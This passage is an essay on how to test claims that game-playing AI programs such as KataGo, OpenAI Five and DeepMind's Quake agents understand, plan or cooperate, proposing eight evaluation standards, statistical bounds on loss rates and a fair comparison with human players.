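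Several recent proposals bring such methods to AI. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) urge researchers to guard against both underestimating and overestimating machines. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell summarises six principles from her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, including running control experiments, varying the test, investigating mechanisms and analysing errors. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmarks. None of these proposals includes searching for exploits within a stated budget or testing play with unfamiliar partners, although both have been very informative in games.

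### Eight standards

The following standards combine these rules with lessons from the research on games.

1. State the capacity and its scope before the test. KataGo understands capture if that means judging the groups that come up in ordinary games, but not if it means judging groups of any shape. People who choose the meaning after seeing the results can always claim to have been right.

2. Name the cheapest rival explanation and test it. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading facial expressions. Freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong was the same kind of test, because it removed the cue that the rival explanation depended on.

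3. Equalise the interface, or measure how much it helps. DeepMind did this for reaction time with its delayed Quake agents. OpenAI did not do it for its Dota program's view of the map.

4. Search for exploits and state the budget. A failed search means little unless readers know how hard the researchers tried. Wang and colleagues report that their passing trick took about 20 days of computation on one V100, a graphics processor, compared with more than 15,000 for KataGo. The cyclic attack took roughly 2,200. They also wanted evidence that the attacker was exploiting a weakness and was not simply a stronger player. For this they looked for a third player that loses to the victim but beats the attacker.

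5. Change the game, and give people the same change. The human players in the HackAtari study made its results convincing, because they showed that most of the altered games were no harder. People should get the same instructions and a similar chance to practise.

6. Change the partners, if the claim is about cooperation. Some of them should come from outside the training method. In Hanabi, an agent can do well with partners trained in the same way and still fail with people.

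7. Change something inside the network, and predict the effect on its behaviour. This needs controls too. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to one part of a network. The researchers who patched squares in Leela's network therefore compared the square they expected to matter with the others.

8. Test outside the game, if the claim is about a general capacity. The new tasks should differ in their rules and goals as well as their appearance. AlphaZero's chess network cannot even take such a test.

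Researchers can easily miss the simplest rival explanation for their results, and often someone else finds it. Mitchell gives an example from research on infants. In 2007 a study reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original team disputed this result, but in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

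Outsiders can do the same for a game program only if they can run it. KataGo's code and networks are public, which is one reason we know so much more about its weaknesses than about OpenAI Five's.

### Why many wins do not bound the worst case

People often take a long run of wins as a sign that a program has no serious weakness. Suppose that a program loses each game with probability p and that the games are independent. The probability of no losses in n games is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest loss rate that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time, we solve

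(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n games without a loss, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the loss rate is below about 3/n. The table applies the exact formula to four winning runs, assuming the games are independent.

| Run without a loss | Games | Upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against professional teams, October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 | 22% |
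| AlphaGo Master online | 60 | 4.9% |
| AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee | 100 | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Five at the start of its public trial | about 459 | 0.65% |

These bounds hold only for opponents drawn from the same pool as those already played. In OpenAI Five's public trial, the program lost 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58 per cent, so the bound of 0.65 per cent from the early games was right on average. Yet one team beat it ten times in a row. At a 0.65 per cent chance of losing each game, the probability of that streak would have been about 1 in 10^22. The program had not changed, but this team was no longer a random draw from the public.

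A program can have a serious weakness after any number of wins if few of its opponents exploit it. Let q be the share of opponents who use a particular exploit, and w the probability that it works. The exploit then adds q·w to the program's loss rate. Suppose a Go program has won a million games without a loss, so its loss rate is below about 3 in a million. If w is 0.973, the cyclic attack's success rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits, q could still be as high as 3.1 in a million. The program could therefore have a perfect record and still lose 97 per cent of games against opponents who use the exploit, as long as hardly any of the opponents it faces do.

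Ten million wins would lower the upper limit on q tenfold but provide no information about w. Someone who deliberately attacks the program makes q equal to 1. The only way to learn about w is to look for the exploit, so the effort put into the search matters more than the length of the winning run.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table lists four claims in order of rising scope, with the minimum evidence for each.

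| Claim | Minimum evidence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It wins this game | Enough games against a stated pool of opponents to bound its loss rate | Frequent losses to that pool |
| It wins this game through better decisions | Wins after researchers have equalised the interface or measured its effect | Its lead disappears at human speed, precision and view |
| It plans in this game | A search procedure in its design, or an intervention that changes an internal plan and changes its moves as predicted | A simple habit predicts its choices just as well, even where the habit leads to disaster |
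| It plans in general | Planning in many games with unfamiliar rules and goals, and in tasks outside games, compared with people under the same conditions | It needs new training for each task |

A program can meet the standard in a lower row without meeting those in the higher rows. Strong play is neither sufficient nor necessary for an ability to plan in many games, as the contrast between AlphaZero and the general game-playing program CadiaPlayer shows. Modest play in fifty unfamiliar games would be better evidence that a system plans in general than another championship win.

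Under the third row, a claim about understanding would require correct answers in unusual positions and a search for exploits. A claim about cooperation would require more success with unfamiliar partners than individual skill can explain.

### Understanding in Go

The claim to test is that a superhuman Go program understands capture, meaning that it can judge whether a group of any shape will live. KataGo is the best program for this test because researchers have attacked it thoroughly. The simplest rival explanation is that its network learned a method of judging groups that works in the positions self-play produces and fails elsewhere.

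KataGo meets the standard for the interface, and it evaluates groups in new positions well enough to beat professionals. But it fails the search for exploits, because new versions of the cyclic attack worked even after it had been trained on the old ones.

The comparison with people is less rigorous because it relies on what strong players say. A controlled trial would show players of known strength groups of stones in several shapes and count their mistakes. KataGo's 2026 transformer networks also have yet to be tested with a new attack. DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, before researchers began training adversaries against Go programs.

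The broad claim therefore fails for the versions of KataGo that researchers have attacked. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that KataGo judges groups extremely well in positions like those it trained on. AlphaGo probably had similar limits, but this is an inference from attacks on other programs in the same family.

### Planning in Dota 2

The claim is that OpenAI Five's network learned to compare future consequences, but it may instead have learned a large set of good habits.

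The program probably won by making better decisions, and researchers were able to read forecasts from its memory, but good habits without any planning would explain both. The best evidence against planning comes from the public trial, where the program repeatedly left its ancient exposed to the same team. However, a planner with a poor model of invisible heroes might make the same mistake.

Two more experiments could have settled the question. One would have altered the forecasts in the program's memory and checked whether the heroes changed course. The Sokoban agent passed that test.

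The second experiment would place the program in a position where a usually successful attack leads to certain defeat. The danger would have to follow from things the program can observe and has encountered separately, such as the enemy's position and the health of its own base. A secret new rule that makes towers explode would be unfair, because no player could foresee the result. Professional players should face the same positions.

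The claim that OpenAI Five planned within Dota has been neither proven nor refuted. There is no evidence that OpenAI Five could plan in general, because it played only Dota.

### Cooperation in Quake

DeepMind claimed that its FTW agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met, including people. It tested them on new maps, with delayed reactions and with human partners, which covered more of the standards than OpenAI Five's tests did.

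However, the results do not rule out individual skill, the simplest rival explanation. To separate teamwork from individual skill, researchers could add a third term to the sum of the two players' ratings, for the points a team gains or loses through cooperation. If individual skill alone gives a mixed team a 5 per cent chance of beating two agents, good teamwork worth 100 rating points would raise it to about 8.6 per cent. Researchers would need about 350 such games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The tournament had too few, since 40 people played seven team games each, and most of those games had other line-ups.

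A more sensitive test would measure how agents respond to their partners. Researchers could pair the same agent with one partner who always guards the flag and another who always attacks. A cooperative agent should attack more with the first and defend more with the second. An agent that divides its time the same way with both is playing well individually but not cooperating. Researchers could also alter the neuron that is active when the teammate holds the flag, to see whether the agent uses that information.

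None of the tests gave a clear failure, but the claim of cooperation remains unsupported. Population-trained agents had trouble playing with people in Overcooked, which is a reason to doubt the claim.

### One standard for people and programs

These standards could be unfairly strict if people would fail them too. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of neural networks often compare them with an idealised picture of human thought. For example, when a critic says that a program lacks "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence, the adjective may only mean that the critic will keep raising the standard.

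In one of Buckner's examples, an infant plays with a toy for ten minutes. If people take in ten to twelve images per second, the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Counting replays also makes Lee Sedol's experience of Go look less meagre. Buckner estimates that Lee has played no more than 50,000 games in his lifetime. If he had replayed each one about a hundred times, in study or in sleep, the total would match the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played before its 100–0 win. In Dota, a devoted player would have to replay everything they ever did more than 13,000 times to match the machine's practice, so the difference there is still enormous.

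Buckner also points out that people chase rewards in ways that look absurd. Some players of the video game Fallout 4 spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points, and nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game. Similarly, the fact that an Atari agent fought enemies in Kangaroo and ignored the joey should not count against its understanding of the game. But the collapse in its performance once the enemies were gone should, because people improved after the same change.

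Testing people on the same tasks can also show that a standard is unfair. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 requires better play than the average person's, so a score of 50 per cent does not show that an AI system learns new games worse than people do.

Researchers can also be too quick to treat a failure as proof that a capacity is missing. Voudouris and colleagues describe early experiments in which dogs could not find a reward that researchers had moved out of sight in a container. The dogs seemed unable to track hidden objects, but they had been following the container, and better tests suggest they can track them.

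In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) list three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability in a language model: a test may require an unrelated skill, the model may have too little computation, or another process in the network may interfere. They also object to dismissing a method merely because people do not use it. A program that adds numbers in an unfamiliar way can still add if its method works for numbers in general. This is compatible with Morgan's canon as long as the canon is used to favor explanations that involve a narrower method, not just a less human one.

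Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis found that language models did much worse than people on letter puzzles when the alphabet was in a new order. Other researchers replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models were bad at. This explanation is worth taking seriously because researchers can test it. If it is right, a model with a counting tool should do about as well on the new puzzles as on those with the usual alphabet.

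For both people and programs, an obstacle can count as a valid excuse for poor performance if removing it restores the performance. Language models that did badly on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly when they could keep their earlier reasoning, so poor memory was a valid excuse. KataGo still lost most games to the cyclic attack when it had an hour per move, so lack of time does not excuse its losses. Leela's network found many of its missed moves after researchers weakened its preference for safety, which suggests that this preference had often interfered with its play. The rules of the Quake tournament barred the human teams from talking, which may excuse their performance, but nobody has tested this. A rematch with headsets would show how much the ban hurt their play.
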